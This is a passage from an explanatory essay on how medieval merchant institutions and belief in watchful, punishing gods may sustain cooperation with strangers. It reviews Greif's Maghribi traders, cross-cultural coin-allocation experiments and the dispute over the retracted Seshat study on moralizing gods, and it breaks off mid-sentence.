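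Greif replies that the "court" in Abūn's letter is a mistranslation of *majlis*, a place where people gather. In Yaḥyā's case, he says, both quarrels were part of the same dispute, and the accuser had already appealed to a court several times without result. The accuser then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Greif has always accepted that Maghribis used courts for other purposes, such as registering agreements and settling accounts. He claims that courts did little to stop distant agents from cheating. In all the sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones.

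Greif makes the stronger case on whether gossip hurt people who had no dispute with the gossipers. He does not fully answer the point about missing records, since most papers from Muslim courts are unlikely to have ended up in a synagogue's store. Yaḥyā also wrote that he would obey a court if his opponents sued him. A few cases can show that traders feared for their reputations, but not that this fear kept most agents honest.

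Greif therefore also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who he thinks relied more on law and on one-to-one relationships. About 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' behaviour, while a historian of sixteenth-century Genoa searched thousands of letters in one archive and found none that shared the details of a deal with outsiders. But these two sets of letters are 500 years apart. Twelfth-century Genoa is closer in time, and there 21% of the traders who appear repeatedly worked both as merchants and as agents for others, compared with 71% of the Maghribis. We would expect this difference if the Maghribis preferred agents who had business of their own to lose.

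The coalition let a Maghribi trust a man he had never met, but only if that man was also a Maghribi. An outsider could not expect later work from other members, so he had less to lose by cheating. Greif finds that at least 550 of the Maghribis' known agents and partners were Maghribis, and at most 10 were Muslims. The Maghribis also hardly ever employed the Jewish traders of Italy as agents, even though they thought trade with Christian Europe was very profitable.

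### Where incentives are not enough

Under the judge's system, merchants don't need morals to trade honestly, consult the judge, bring complaints or pay what they owe. They do need a shared idea of what counts as cheating, and enough confidence in one another to start using the judge. Conscience matters most in the judge himself, because a cheat might offer him more for a clean record than his fees are worth.

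Between towns, the community responsibility system requires only that each town wants to keep trading with the other. Within a town, it requires people to accept that an innocent man may lose his goods for a neighbour's debt, which becomes harder as neighbours turn into strangers. The Maghribis needed the most agreement, because their letters spread accusations and no trial gave a verdict that everyone had to accept. One historian whom Greif cites found that the trader Abūn cleared his name but still had trouble finding partners.

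None of these systems gives a selfish merchant a reason to be honest on his last voyage, when he has no later trade to lose. If he is honest anyway, his fairness to strangers does not depend on reward. Years of profitable honesty might have made it a habit, as David Rand's theory of social heuristics would predict, but historians can rarely tell habit from calculation in merchants' letters. Around 1050, Khallūf ben Mūsā in Palermo sold another trader's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although no law required it and he was planning to do less business with the man. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation, but he may also have thought sharing was fair.

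## Do people who believe in watchful gods cooperate more with strangers?

People who think their god sees and punishes wrongdoing are, on average, somewhat fairer to distant strangers of their own religion. It is harder to establish that the belief causes the fairness. People of other religions also benefit, but only in some places.

Unlike the merchants' institutions, religion could give a selfish merchant a reason to deal fairly even on his last voyage, if he expected God to punish him for cheating.

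### How a god could police strangers

A god who sees everything knows a trader's record even in a port where no customer does. Suppose again that cheating a customer saves the trader 1. If he thinks there is an even chance that his god will punish him with an illness he would pay 3 to avoid, he expects to lose the equivalent of 1.5 by cheating, which is more than he would save. The town doesn't have to pay an inspector to deter him. This works whether or not the god exists, because the trader acts on what he expects.

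Fear of a god therefore avoids much of the second-order free-rider problem, since nobody has to take on the burden of punishing cheats. Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, also explain how the belief could spread. People who grow up with such a god learn to treat a wider circle of people impartially, so they form more stable cooperative relationships, and others become more likely to adopt their beliefs. But people often see cheats prosper, which makes the god's punishment harder to believe in. A trader who privately doubts the god can also profit from believers' honesty, so a community has to keep the belief convincing.

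Comparing religious people with non-religious people cannot test whether belief in a watchful god increases cooperation, because religion includes much more than fear of a god. In *Religion and Morality*, McKay and Whitehouse (2014) compare religion to the constellation Orion, which people see as one figure although its stars may not form a natural unit. One scheme they describe divides religion into believing in gods or other unseen forces, bonding through ritual, behaving by moral rules and belonging to a community. A churchgoer might be generous because of any of these, and the world-religion variable that Henrich and colleagues used in 2010 combined them all.

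Belief in a watchful god can itself be divided into three parts:

- **Monitoring:** the god knows what people do, and perhaps what they think.
- **Punishment:** the god harms people who break the rules.
- **Moral concern:** the rules include how people treat one another.

A god can have one of these properties without the others. A spirit may punish anyone who fishes in its pool but not mind if the fishermen cheat each other. A god may see every theft and forgive all of them. Whether people believe in a punishing or a forgiving god seems to matter, at least among students. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes research in which university students who believed more strongly in a punitive, angry God tended to cheat least on an academic task, while those who believed more strongly in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more.

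### Thirty coins and a die

In 2013, Purzycki and colleagues set out to measure whether such beliefs go with fairness to strangers among people who are not students. They studied 591 people at eight sites. Two were on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu and two in Fiji, and the others were in Tanzania, Mauritius, Brazil and the Tyva Republic in southern Siberia. At each site, they used interviews to choose the god who came closest to being all-knowing, punitive and concerned with morals, which they called the moralistic god. Where they could, they also chose a local god or spirit with less of these qualities. The players' partners included a distant fellow believer, someone who worshipped the same moralistic god in a place the players were unlikely to visit. For example:

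| Site | Moralistic god | Local god or spirit | Distant fellow believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Kalpapen, a creator god | Tupunus, a garden spirit | Someone from another village that keeps traditional beliefs |
| Hadza camps, Tanzania | Haine | Ishoko, whom some Hadza consider the same god | A Hadza at another, unspecified camp |
| Pointe aux Piments, Mauritius | Shiva | A *nam*, similar to a soul | A Hindu from a small, distant village |
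| Kyzyl, Tyva Republic | Buddha-Burgan | A spirit that rules over a place | Someone from a mining town four hours away by car |
| Yasawa, Fiji | The Christian God | Ancestor spirits | A Fijian Christian from another island |

The players took part in the random allocation game, which measures whether people follow a fair rule when they could break it unseen. Each player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours, say black and white. Each cup belongs to a particular person. For every coin, the player does the following:

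1. He thinks of the cup he would like the coin to go into.
2. He rolls the die.
3. If it shows black, he puts the coin in that cup. If it shows white, he puts it in the other one.

A dishonest player can ignore the die or pretend he was thinking of the other cup. Because he chooses the cup only in his head, someone secretly watching could not detect the pretence, but a god who reads minds could.

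An honest player puts an average of 15 coins in each cup, whichever person he prefers. Luck often moves one player's total by 3 coins either way, so only a group's average can reveal cheating, as with the die rolls in Greenland. The average of 100 honest players would rarely be more than about half a coin away from 15. If 100 players average only 12 coins for a stranger, they have withheld about a fifth of the coins he should have received.

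Each person played two games. In one, the cups belonged to the player and a distant fellow believer, and in the other to a local fellow believer and a distant one. The two games together were worth about a day's local wage. The Hadza, who use little cash, played with tokens that were each worth about 227 grams of maize.

The results appeared in *Nature* in 2016. According to the University of British Columbia page *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, people who rated their god as more moralistic, knowledgeable and punishing gave more to distant fellow believers. Belief in a god who rewards people did not explain the result. In a comment published alongside the study, Dominic Johnson, who had argued for the importance of fear of God in a book, called it the most explicit evidence yet that belief in supernatural punishment had increased cooperation in human societies.

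### How large is the difference?

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, added 1,637 participants to the original 591. The new sites included the Turkana and Samburu of Kenya, the city of Kananga in Congo, a town in Peru and the Indian city of Mysore. Many people also played a dictator game, in which they divided 10 coins between two cups as they liked rather than by rolling a die. Some rounds included a cup for an outsider, a member of another religion in a distant village. The researchers chose outsiders whose group was not in direct conflict with the players.

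After the games, players answered four yes-or-no questions about whether their god could and would watch and punish people. Their answers gave a score from 0 (no to all four) to 1 (yes to all four). The table shows how much more or less a player with a score of 1 gave to the second person in each pair. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how imprecise the estimates are.

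| The two cups | Random allocation game: change in the odds that a coin goes to the second person | Dictator game: change in coins, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The player or a distant fellow believer | +26% (+6% to +49%) | +1.25 (+0.25 to +2.24) |
| A local fellow believer or a distant one | +22% (+3% to +45%) | +0.89 (+0.07 to +1.70) |
| The player or an outsider | +8% (−21% to +49%) | +1.23 (+0.08 to +2.39) |
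| A distant fellow believer or an outsider | −10% (−34% to +24%) | −0.33 (−1.20 to +0.54) |

The percentages in the random allocation game are changes in odds, so the effects in coins are proportionally smaller. If players with a score of 0 put 13 of their 30 coins in the stranger's cup, the odds are 13 to 17. Raising those odds by 26% brings the total to about 14.7 coins, close to the 15 expected from honest play. That is a gain of about 1.7 coins, with a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 3. In the dictator game, the gain of 1.25 coins is an eighth of the stake.

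Few players scored 0, though, and the most common score was 1. Two neighbours are therefore more likely to differ by one answer than by four. One extra yes goes with a difference of about 0.4 of a coin out of 30 in the random allocation game and 0.3 of a coin out of 10 in the dictator game. Such differences could matter over thousands of dealings but would be too small to notice in any single one.

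The study's main strength is that it compares people at the same site, so the pattern can't simply reflect a difference between a Christian town and a foragers' camp, as the 2010 world-religion result might have. Lang and colleagues also accounted for players' worries about money and food, their views of the police, and their beliefs about how much their god rewarded people and how much the local god or spirit watched and punished. None of these reliably predicted generosity to distant fellow believers.

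The evidence is thinner than the total of 2,228 participants suggests. The full regression for the random allocation game covered about 600 people at 12 sites, and the one for the dictator game covered about 800 people at nine. The full models left out the Hadza, the Samburu and the Hindu villagers of Lovu in Fiji because there was no data on their beliefs about a local god. The random allocation results include the participants from the 2016 study, so they don't independently replicate it. The dictator game results are better confirmation because they come entirely from new participants. Lang and colleagues also discarded data from 72 people because two assistants at one site had faked results.

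Both studies measured beliefs and behaviour at about the same time, so people's honesty might influence their beliefs about gods, rather than the other way around. Someone with a strict conscience may play fairly and also imagine a strict god. The researchers ran the games before asking about gods, which avoided reminding people of divine punishment before they played. But a player who had just kept the stranger's coins could then describe God as less concerned about such behaviour.

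One study, however, found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and donations to charity. In this work, cited in *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023), Ge and colleagues had a culturally diverse group of people play games across communities. They concluded that reputation drove cooperation.

### Does the god have to care about morals?

In both the 2016 and 2019 studies, players who said their god cared more about punishing theft, lying and murder did not reliably treat strangers better. This result does not fit the theory, because if people fear a god who punishes them for mistreating others, the god's moral concern should matter as much as his power.

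Bendixen and colleagues suspected that those three fixed questions were a poor measure of what people think about their gods. They used another part of the same project's interviews, in which players had freely listed what angered their god. Pairs of coders had sorted the answers into 12 categories. A player's moral score was the share of their answers that concerned behaviour that harms or helps other people. Someone who listed stealing, lying and two ritual offences would score 0.5. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the results.

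They compared players who listed only moral offences with players who listed none, using data from more than 1,000 people in each game, and found no reliable difference across the sites. Among the Hadza, on Yasawa, in Mauritius and at the Peruvian site, players who listed only moral offences were about 5 percentage points more likely to give a coin to the stranger in the random allocation game between themselves and a distant fellow believer. That is 1.5 coins out of 30, about the same as the effect of going from no to yes on all four questions about watching and punishing. But these estimates were too imprecise to rule out little or no effect, and elsewhere the difference was close to zero or slightly negative. The difference was even smaller when players chose between a local and a distant fellow believer.

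The result did not change when the researchers used the old questions about theft, lying and murder, or counted only offences related to sharing and exchange. They also tested whether moral concern matters only when the god is both knowledgeable and punitive. They found no reliable sign of this, though they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect it. Knowledge and punishment were each still generally associated with more giving, especially knowledge.

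The two sets of findings are consistent if players at each site already agreed that their moralistic god cared how people treat one another. The researchers had chosen these gods because local people believed this about them. A player who listed only ritual offences probably still thought that his god disapproved of stealing, so the study compared gods who all had some moral concern but differed in how much. The differences in how likely players thought the god was to notice and act were more informative.

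In the 2019 study, players who believed that their local god or spirit watched and punished people gave no more to distant fellow believers than players who did not. This suggests that a god's power to watch and punish is not enough to increase such giving. These gods seemed less interested in how people treat one another, but many were also tied to one place, so a villager might not expect one to defend a stranger elsewhere. The comparison therefore can't show whether moral concern or geographical reach makes the difference.

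Bendixen and colleagues suggest other explanations. Players may not have connected a game of cups and coins with the offences that anger their god, especially if they had listed murder or violence. Some may also have thought it right to favour a neighbour over a distant believer, in which case a moral god would not make them impartial. The positive trends in the random allocation game appeared mostly where players gave strangers less than 40% of the coins, so moral belief may make selfish players fairer without making fair players generous. Gods' concerns may also reflect the problems that a community faces and help it to solve them through rituals and shared rules, which coin games do not measure.

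### Do reminders of God make people fairer?

If belief in a watchful god causes fairness, reminding believers of the god should make them fairer. Psychologists call such a reminder a prime. Some primes are obvious, such as holding the experiment in a church. Participants may not notice others, such as religious words in a task where they unscramble sentences.

In *God Is Watching You* (2007), Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that people subtly reminded of God gave more to an anonymous stranger in a dictator game. The result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the monitoring mechanism, but later attempts to repeat the experiment failed. The *God Is Watching You* page in the replication register run by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists two. Gomes and McCullough's preregistered 2015 study found no statistically significant effect. Miyatake and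 Higuchi's 2017 study with Japanese students is weaker evidence against the result, since a religious word may not make a Japanese student think of a god who punishes selfishness.

In a 2016 meta-analysis of many published and unpublished reminder experiments, Shariff and colleagues concluded that religious reminders have a small but reliable effect on behaviour. The effect occurred mainly among religious people, and obvious reminders worked better than subtle ones. Both patterns fit the theory, because someone who doesn't believe in a god has no divine punishment to remember. They also help explain why subtle reminders might fail among people with varying beliefs.

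A meta-analysis can still mislead if successful experiments are easier to publish. If 40 laboratories test a religious reminder that does nothing, about one will probably find a convincing increase in generosity by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, the only published result will be a success. Statisticians can try to correct for the missing failures, but *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications* (2015) found that the corrections gave contradictory answers for religious reminders, with one leaving an effect in place. It concluded that only a large preregistered replication project could settle the question. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough still considered it unsettled in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (2018). They designed two more experiments, partly to test whether reminders affect only people who would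 otherwise give little.

Lang and colleagues tested reminders of gods outside the laboratory. At some sites, people played either inside a temple or in an ordinary place. At others, the mat or tablecloth carried religious pictures, or the experimenter mentioned the god aloud. In games with distant fellow believers, people reminded of the moralistic god gave no more than people given no special reminder. People reminded of a local god gave less, with odds of putting a coin in the stranger's cup 11% to 15% lower than those of people reminded of the moralistic god. This gap might arise because local gods make people favour their neighbours, rather than because moralistic gods make them fairer.

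Lang and colleagues offer two reasons why the reminders had no effect. Most believers already gave the stranger close to half, which is about the most that people usually give to strangers, so reminders could change little. The labels on the cups named the recipients' religion, which may itself have reminded everybody. Both are plausible, but they also make the hypothesis difficult to test.

Bendixen and colleagues describe one more promising experiment, which Townsend and colleagues ran among the Ik of Uganda. Participants gave more to a needy, anonymous person after the researchers reminded them of possible supernatural punishment. However, the recipient came from the participants' own community, so the experiment shows little about generosity to distant strangers. Overall, the reminder experiments give much weaker support than the surveys of belief, although only experiments can show cause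 directly.

### Fellow believers and outsiders

A Hindu in Mauritius who gives fairly to a Hindu he has never met is cooperating with a stranger, but one who shares his rules and perhaps his fear of the same god. McKay and Whitehouse warn that researchers often treat "prosocial" behaviour as kindness in general, when behaviour that benefits one's group can harm people outside it. If belief makes someone take coins from an outsider to give to a fellow believer, it extends his cooperation to more people, but he still favours his own group over outsiders.

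Lang and colleagues explain why a religion might encourage cooperation only among its own members. Members of another religion may follow different rules, or may not apply their rules to outsiders, so cooperating with them is risky. But a religion that wants converts has a reason to treat outsiders well, as long as the groups are not fighting over land or values. The researchers therefore expected belief to make little difference when players divided coins between themselves and an outsider, and expected strong believers to favour a fellow believer over an outsider.

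The results only partly matched these predictions. In the random allocation game, players who believed more strongly in a watching, punishing god were no fairer to outsiders. In the dictator game, they gave outsiders up to 1.23 more coins, but this was clear only after accounting for how close and how similar players felt to the outsiders' group. When choosing between a fellow believer and an outsider, strong believers slightly favoured the fellow believer, but the difference could easily have been chance.

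The average may combine two opposite patterns. At Christian sites, people with stronger belief gave more to the outsider in that choice, while at the other sites they gave less. This fits the idea that religions seeking converts are kinder to outsiders. But Lang and colleagues found this difference in an exploratory analysis and say they would need larger samples and other religions with a universal message to be confident. Christian sites also differ from the others in ways besides religion. At some sites the researchers could not separate faith from ethnicity, so the outsider may also have belonged to another ethnic group.

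Unexpectedly, players whom the researchers had reminded of the moralistic god gave more when they could either keep coins or give them to an outsider. In the random allocation game, players without the reminder had 9% lower odds of giving the outsider a coin. In the dictator game, the reminder added an estimated 0.36 of a coin, though the true effect could be zero. The reminder didn't lead players to give outsiders more than half the coins.

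A religion could make worshippers fairer to outsiders through its teaching about God, but more hostile to them through loyalty to the congregation. *Maternal religiosity and social support to mothers* (Chvaja, Spake and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which thinking about their god made people more cooperative with members of other religions, and studies in which Israelis who took their god's perspective were less inclined to dehumanize Palestinians. Collective ritual sometimes has the opposite effect. McKay and Whitehouse cite research that linked attendance at religious services with support for suicide attacks.

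In their own study, Chvaja and colleagues looked for parochialism in daily life. In 2022 and 2023, they interviewed 567 mothers around Pittsburgh, about 40% of whom had no religion, and asked who had helped them over the past year. Mothers who were more religious got help with housework more often from Christians, but not from non-religious people. The researchers found no such pattern for emotional support. They think religious practice signals to fellow believers that a mother is a reliable partner, and that this kind of cooperation depends on a shared religion.

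Strangers hardly appear in the Pittsburgh data. About 85% of the housework helpers were husbands, partners or close relatives, and only 4% were unpaid non-relatives. The study also measured the help religious mothers received, not the help they gave. It shows that a shared faith can matter even inside a family, where people have many other reasons to help.

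## Did moralizing gods come before or after large societies?

People who believe that a god watches and punishes them are slightly fairer, on average, to distant strangers of their own faith. If this was also true thousands of years ago, such beliefs could have helped villages grow into cities and states. But the beliefs may instead have appeared after large societies existed. The most ambitious study of which came first was retracted. Belief in spirits who punish a few kinds of wrongdoing seems to be older than most large states, while religions concerned mainly with morality seem mostly to be younger. The evidence for both dates is poor.

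### The Big Gods hypothesis

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, who co-wrote the 2007 study on reminders of God, set out the hypothesis in his 2013 book *Big Gods*. He uses the term for powerful gods who know everything, intervene in human affairs and care how people behave.

Norenzayan and colleagues argue that belief in watchful gods and the growth of societies reinforced each other. People easily imagine unseen minds, so every society has had spirits of some kind, but most had limited powers and little interest in how people treated one another. Some groups came to believe in a god who watched more closely. Their members cheated each other less when nobody was looking and spent less effort on catching cheats, so these groups could grow without falling apart. Larger groups then conquered their neighbours, won converts or inspired imitators, which spread the belief further, an example of cultural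 group selection. For example, the anthropologist Jean Ensminger suggests that the Orma, herders in Kenya, took up Islam partly because Muslims shared rules of exchange, trusted one another and had access to credit.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that, over a span of 120 years, religious communes in nineteenth-century America lasted four times as long on average as secular ones. A later analysis of 83 communes found that the religious ones imposed more than twice as many restrictions on their members, on matters such as food, possessions and sex, and that those with more restrictions lasted longer. This suggests that religion can hold a group together, but strict rules and shared sacrifice might do so without any fear of a god.

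The order of events that the hypothesis predicts has changed over time. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) points out that in the early version, belief in moralizing gods drove the first rise of complex societies, so the gods should appear before it. In the later version, the gods were one of several things that helped already complex societies grow. That version is harder to test because the gods could appear at almost any point, but it still implies that societies grew faster with these gods than they would have without them. If large societies instead produce such gods, the gods should appear after the growth and do nothing to speed it up.

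### Larger societies more often have moralizing gods

Anthropologists first studied the question with databases that summarise written descriptions of hundreds of societies. *Belief in moralizing gods* (Roes and Raymond, 2003) found that larger societies are more likely to believe in moralizing gods and fight more with outsiders. Such gods appear in fewer than 10% of the smallest societies in these databases. Roes had already found in *The Size of Societies, Stratification, and Belief in High Gods* that the link between size and belief did not seem to depend on the region or on how unequal the society was.

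Roes and Raymond thought that groups competed for rich land and that larger groups tended to win. But larger groups are more likely to split. To stay together, they need moral rules that nobody dares to challenge, and a god can provide them. In this account, gods help a society survive after it has become large, but they aren't the reason it grew.

The correlation cannot show which came first, because each society appears in the database only once, at roughly the time when someone described it. Societies also borrow beliefs from one another. If ten large societies believe in a moralizing god, but nine of them learned about him from missionaries sent by the tenth, they provide only one example of a large society developing such a god. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *The State and the Supernatural* revisited the 2003 study with different methods and found that the spread of beliefs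 between places was the strongest influence on which societies had moralizing gods. It also found these gods less often in resource-rich environments and among societies frequently at war with outsiders, the reverse of what Roes and Raymond's account suggests.

### A family tree of Pacific cultures

The Austronesian languages, spoken across the Pacific and much of Southeast Asia, allow a better test. They split from one another as their speakers settled new islands, so researchers can use them to draw a dated family tree of the cultures and estimate what earlier cultures were like. Watts, Greenhill and colleagues (2015), in *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods*, used this tree to study whether religious beliefs or political complexity evolved first.

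Researchers tested two kinds of belief separately. A moralizing high god is a creator who punishes immoral behaviour. Broad supernatural punishment also includes punishment by local spirits, ancestors and impersonal forces such as karma.

*Pulotu*, a paper on the database the team used, names the statistical method. The method sorts cultures into four groups by whether they have the belief and whether they are politically complex or simple. A computer then estimates how often cultures moved from one group to another along the branches of the tree. If simple cultures with the belief became complex more often than those without it, the belief probably came first and may have helped.

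Watts and colleagues found that broad supernatural punishment preceded political complexity, but moralizing high gods did not. Nautilus' *Which Comes First, Big Cities or Big Gods?* (2015) reports that of 96 cultures, 37 believed in broad supernatural punishment, 22 were politically complex and only 6, mostly in Southeast Asia, had moralizing high gods. The team thinks these gods arose from exchange between societies that were already complex. Norenzayan considered the results broadly consistent with his view, since he regards punishing spirits as forerunners of Big Gods.

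The evidence is thin in both cases. Six cultures, most of them in the same region, may represent only one or two independent events. Punishing spirits are more common, but 27 of the 74 simple cultures (36%) had them, compared with 10 of the 22 complex ones (45%). Because the difference is so small, the case for belief coming first depends heavily on the family tree.

That is a risk, because people can adopt a new god without changing their language. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* used a similar tree for hunter-gatherers, and belief in high gods fitted it worst of all the traits studied. The belief scored 0.1, which means that the tree needs about ten separate changes to explain it. A trait that arose once and never disappeared would score 1. However, an earlier study by Currie and Mace found that belief in high gods changed relatively slowly among Austronesian and Bantu societies,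 so the method suits the Pacific better than hunter-gatherers in general.

### The Seshat study

Databases of past societies can record the order of events directly. The largest, Seshat, records which society occupied each of its sample regions in each century and what that society was like. In 2019, a team led by the Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used Seshat data on 414 societies in 30 regions for *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, published in *Nature*. They combined 51 measures, such as population, territory and levels of government, into a complexity score from 0 to 1.

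For 12 regions, the team had complexity scores from both before and after the first evidence of a moralizing god, a category that here included other forms of supernatural punishment. Complexity had risen about five times faster before these gods appeared than after, the opposite of what would be expected if they had helped societies grow. Moralizing gods seemed to appear only after societies had passed about a million people, a size the team called a megasociety.

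The result depends on dating the gods correctly, and records of belief are patchy. In an invented region, people begin to believe in century 4 that a god punishes cheats. In century 8 a state forms, the population jumps and scribes start writing about the god. No earlier record of religion survives.

| Century | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
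| Complexity score | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Do people believe in the god? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surviving record | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | yes | yes | yes |
| Record with blanks coded as "absent" | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A researcher who codes the blanks as "absent" dates the god to century 8. Complexity rose by 0.50 in the seven centuries before that date and by 0.07 in the two centuries after it, so growth looks about twice as fast before the god appeared. Moving the date back by just one century reverses the result:

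| Date given to the god | Growth per century before | Growth per century after |
|---|---|---|
| Century 8 (blanks coded as "absent") | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| Century 7 | 0.030 | 0.130 |
| Century 4 (the true date) | 0.020 | 0.085 |

Most of the reversal comes from the jump between centuries 7 and 8, which counts as growth before the god appeared on one dating and after it appeared on the others. A researcher who leaves the blanks unfilled has only three centuries of data, all with the god present, and so cannot compare before and after.

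### The missing entries

In 2021, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues showed in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that 490 of the 801 Seshat entries on moralizing gods analyzed by Whitehouse's team, or 61%, were marked "unknown". Of the rest, 299 recorded that such gods were present and 12 that they were absent. Whitehouse's team had converted all the unknowns into absences, which raised the number of absences from 12 to 502, and did not mention this in their description of the methods.

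Data were missing mostly for the less complex societies, where they mattered most. Of the 390 entries for societies with complexity scores below 0.4, 382 contained no information about moralizing gods. Only one of the 12 regions, in China, had an entry listing moralizing gods as absent before they first appeared in the record, and historians dispute that entry.

Beheim and colleagues point out that coding a blank as "absent" assumes that any belief in a moralizing god would certainly have been recorded in the database. That would require someone to have written the belief down, the text to have survived, scholars to have understood it, and Seshat's researchers to have found their work. Social complexity is easier to detect, because large buildings and coins can survive without any writing. Belief in moralizing gods therefore tends to be recorded later than the growth it might have helped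 to cause. In the 2019 data, moralizing gods first appear in Hawaii only when Europeans arrived and wrote about local beliefs.

When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century in all 12 regions, the result reversed, and complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. Instead of counting every unknown entry as "absent", they also tried three standard treatments of missing data: leaving those entries out, filling them with values drawn from the known entries, and treating presence and absence as equally likely. With each treatment, moralizing gods became probable in societies much smaller than a million people. One of their models estimated that the gods emerged, on average, about 960 years before they were first recorded.

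That last figure should not be treated as a real date. About 96% of the known entries record a moralizing god, so a model fitted to them has hardly any examples of societies without one and will predict such gods nearly everywhere. Leaving out the blanks also assumes that undocumented societies were like documented ones of similar complexity. This is more reasonable than assuming that none of the undocumented societies had moralizing gods, but it is still a guess. LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021) quotes one of the critics, Michael Muthukrishna, who claims only that the reanalysis reopens the debate and that such beliefs may have evolved together with large civilisations.

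### Gods who arrived with an empire

In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (2019), Patrick Savage, one of Whitehouse's co-authors, replied to an early version of the critique. He argued that historians already know that neighbouring complex societies brought moralizing gods to six of the 12 regions. Moving the arrival date back by a century would put Zoroastrianism in what is now Pakistan before the Persian Empire introduced it there.

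For the other six regions, Savage tested how much earlier the gods would have to have appeared to reverse the result. Moving their appearance back 100 years reversed it in none of the regions, 200 years in one, and 300 years in two. Reversing it in three took 500 years, which he considered an extremely large margin of error. However, Beheim and colleagues report that the pooled test for these six regions gave much the same result as the test for all 12. The two findings may be compatible, because Savage counted regions one at a time, while a pooled test gives more influence to regions with large changes.

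Savage is right that shifting the date by a century makes little sense in regions where an empire brought the god. But those regions are also poor evidence against the Big Gods hypothesis, which predicts that growing societies will carry their gods to the places they conquer. The hypothesis depends on whether belief helped the empire grow in its homeland, and we can't tell that from the date when it conquered another region.

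Conquest also distorted the original test. For 400 BCE, Seshat lists the Deccan, a region of India, with a population of 20,000. A century later an empire ruled the region, so the database lists it with the empire's 18 million people, writing and gods. In the following century, after the empire had gone, the population is 20,000 again. The region's complexity score went from 0.31 to 0.88 and back to 0.31, which counted in the test as rapid growth before the gods and a collapse after them. When Beheim and colleagues left out the three conquered regions, growth before the gods was only about twice as fast as growth afterwards, instead of five times as fast.

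Another difficulty is that the score cannot exceed 1. A region that has reached 0.9 can gain only 0.1 more, so its growth must slow whether or not anyone there believes in a moralizing god. If moralizing gods tend to first appear in the record when societies are already large, growth will usually look slower afterward.

### Retraction and reanalysis

Beheim and colleagues posted their critique online in May 2019, soon after the original study came out. *Nature* took about 21 months to accept it, according to Retraction Watch (2021). Whitehouse's team then retracted the study. They acknowledged that they should have labelled moralizing gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the data, instead of leaving them "unknown" and converting those entries during the analysis. They said that their conclusions still held but that the new analyses differed too much from the old ones to let the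 article stand.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The critics included Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich, who had developed the Big Gods hypothesis together, and six of them worked on a different database of religious history. The critics could find the problem only because Whitehouse's team had published its data and code. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing.

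The corrected study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), reaffirmed the main finding with a larger database. It reports that the largest increases in complexity came before Big Gods. It also reports that Big Gods did not contribute to the growth of complex societies in the way the hypothesis predicts.

The new database relies on experts' judgments instead of an automatic rule. For example, Turchin and colleagues infer that morality was not the main concern of religion in the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. They also infer that people there believed in supernatural punishment for individual wrongdoers, because the oath formulas of related cultures suggest that gods punished oath-breakers. They marked entries "unknown" where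 they had too little evidence, as for the Mande people of the inland Niger Delta.

Benjamin Purzycki, another critic, and his colleagues objected that most of the blanks had simply become "inferred absent". Turchin and colleagues replied that they had explained every inference in more than 400 pages of notes and tables, and that they had recorded punishing gods or spirits in several small societies with little or no writing. One was Hawaii, whose entry now begins in 1000 CE, roughly eight centuries earlier than before. That change makes Savage's figure of half a millennium look less extreme.

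Having an expert infer a missing value is better than automatically entering zero. But experts who assume that beliefs documented in one period also held in earlier ones can still date moralizing gods too late if an early belief left no trace. The Paris Basin inference covers more than 3,000 years, and almost everything written about religion there comes from the end of that period or later.

The reanalysis also used a stricter definition of moralizing religion. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, scored each society on seven features, including whether morality was the religion's main concern, whether punishment was certain, and whether both elites and commoners believed in it. A religion with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score. A religion with three of the seven therefore scored about 0.06, although its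 followers might well fear punishment for cheating. The researchers also ran their analyses with a score that added up the features.

On that scale, Egypt was the first region to reach a high level. Mesopotamia and northern India followed nearly 2,000 years later, in the middle of the first millennium BCE, and most other regions did so after 1 CE. But the experts also assessed religions that grew up within a single culture, rather than being founded by a prophet or teacher. They found limited supernatural punishment of immoral behaviour in 16 of these, a high level in two and none in nine, and the rest were too uncertain to classify. Two-thirds of the religions they could classify had at least some. This fits the Austronesian result, and much of the remaining dispute is about how moral a religion has to be to count as moralizing.

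### War, wealth and mutual policing

Turchin and colleagues propose that warfare produced both large societies and moralizing religions. When states compete, those whose people cooperate are more likely to survive, and a religion that teaches loyalty and fairness may help to unite an empire of many peoples. The researchers measured the intensity of warfare by how advanced a society's weapons and defences were and by whether it used cavalry. They then estimated what predicts a society's religion score in each century, using a model that in simplified form reads

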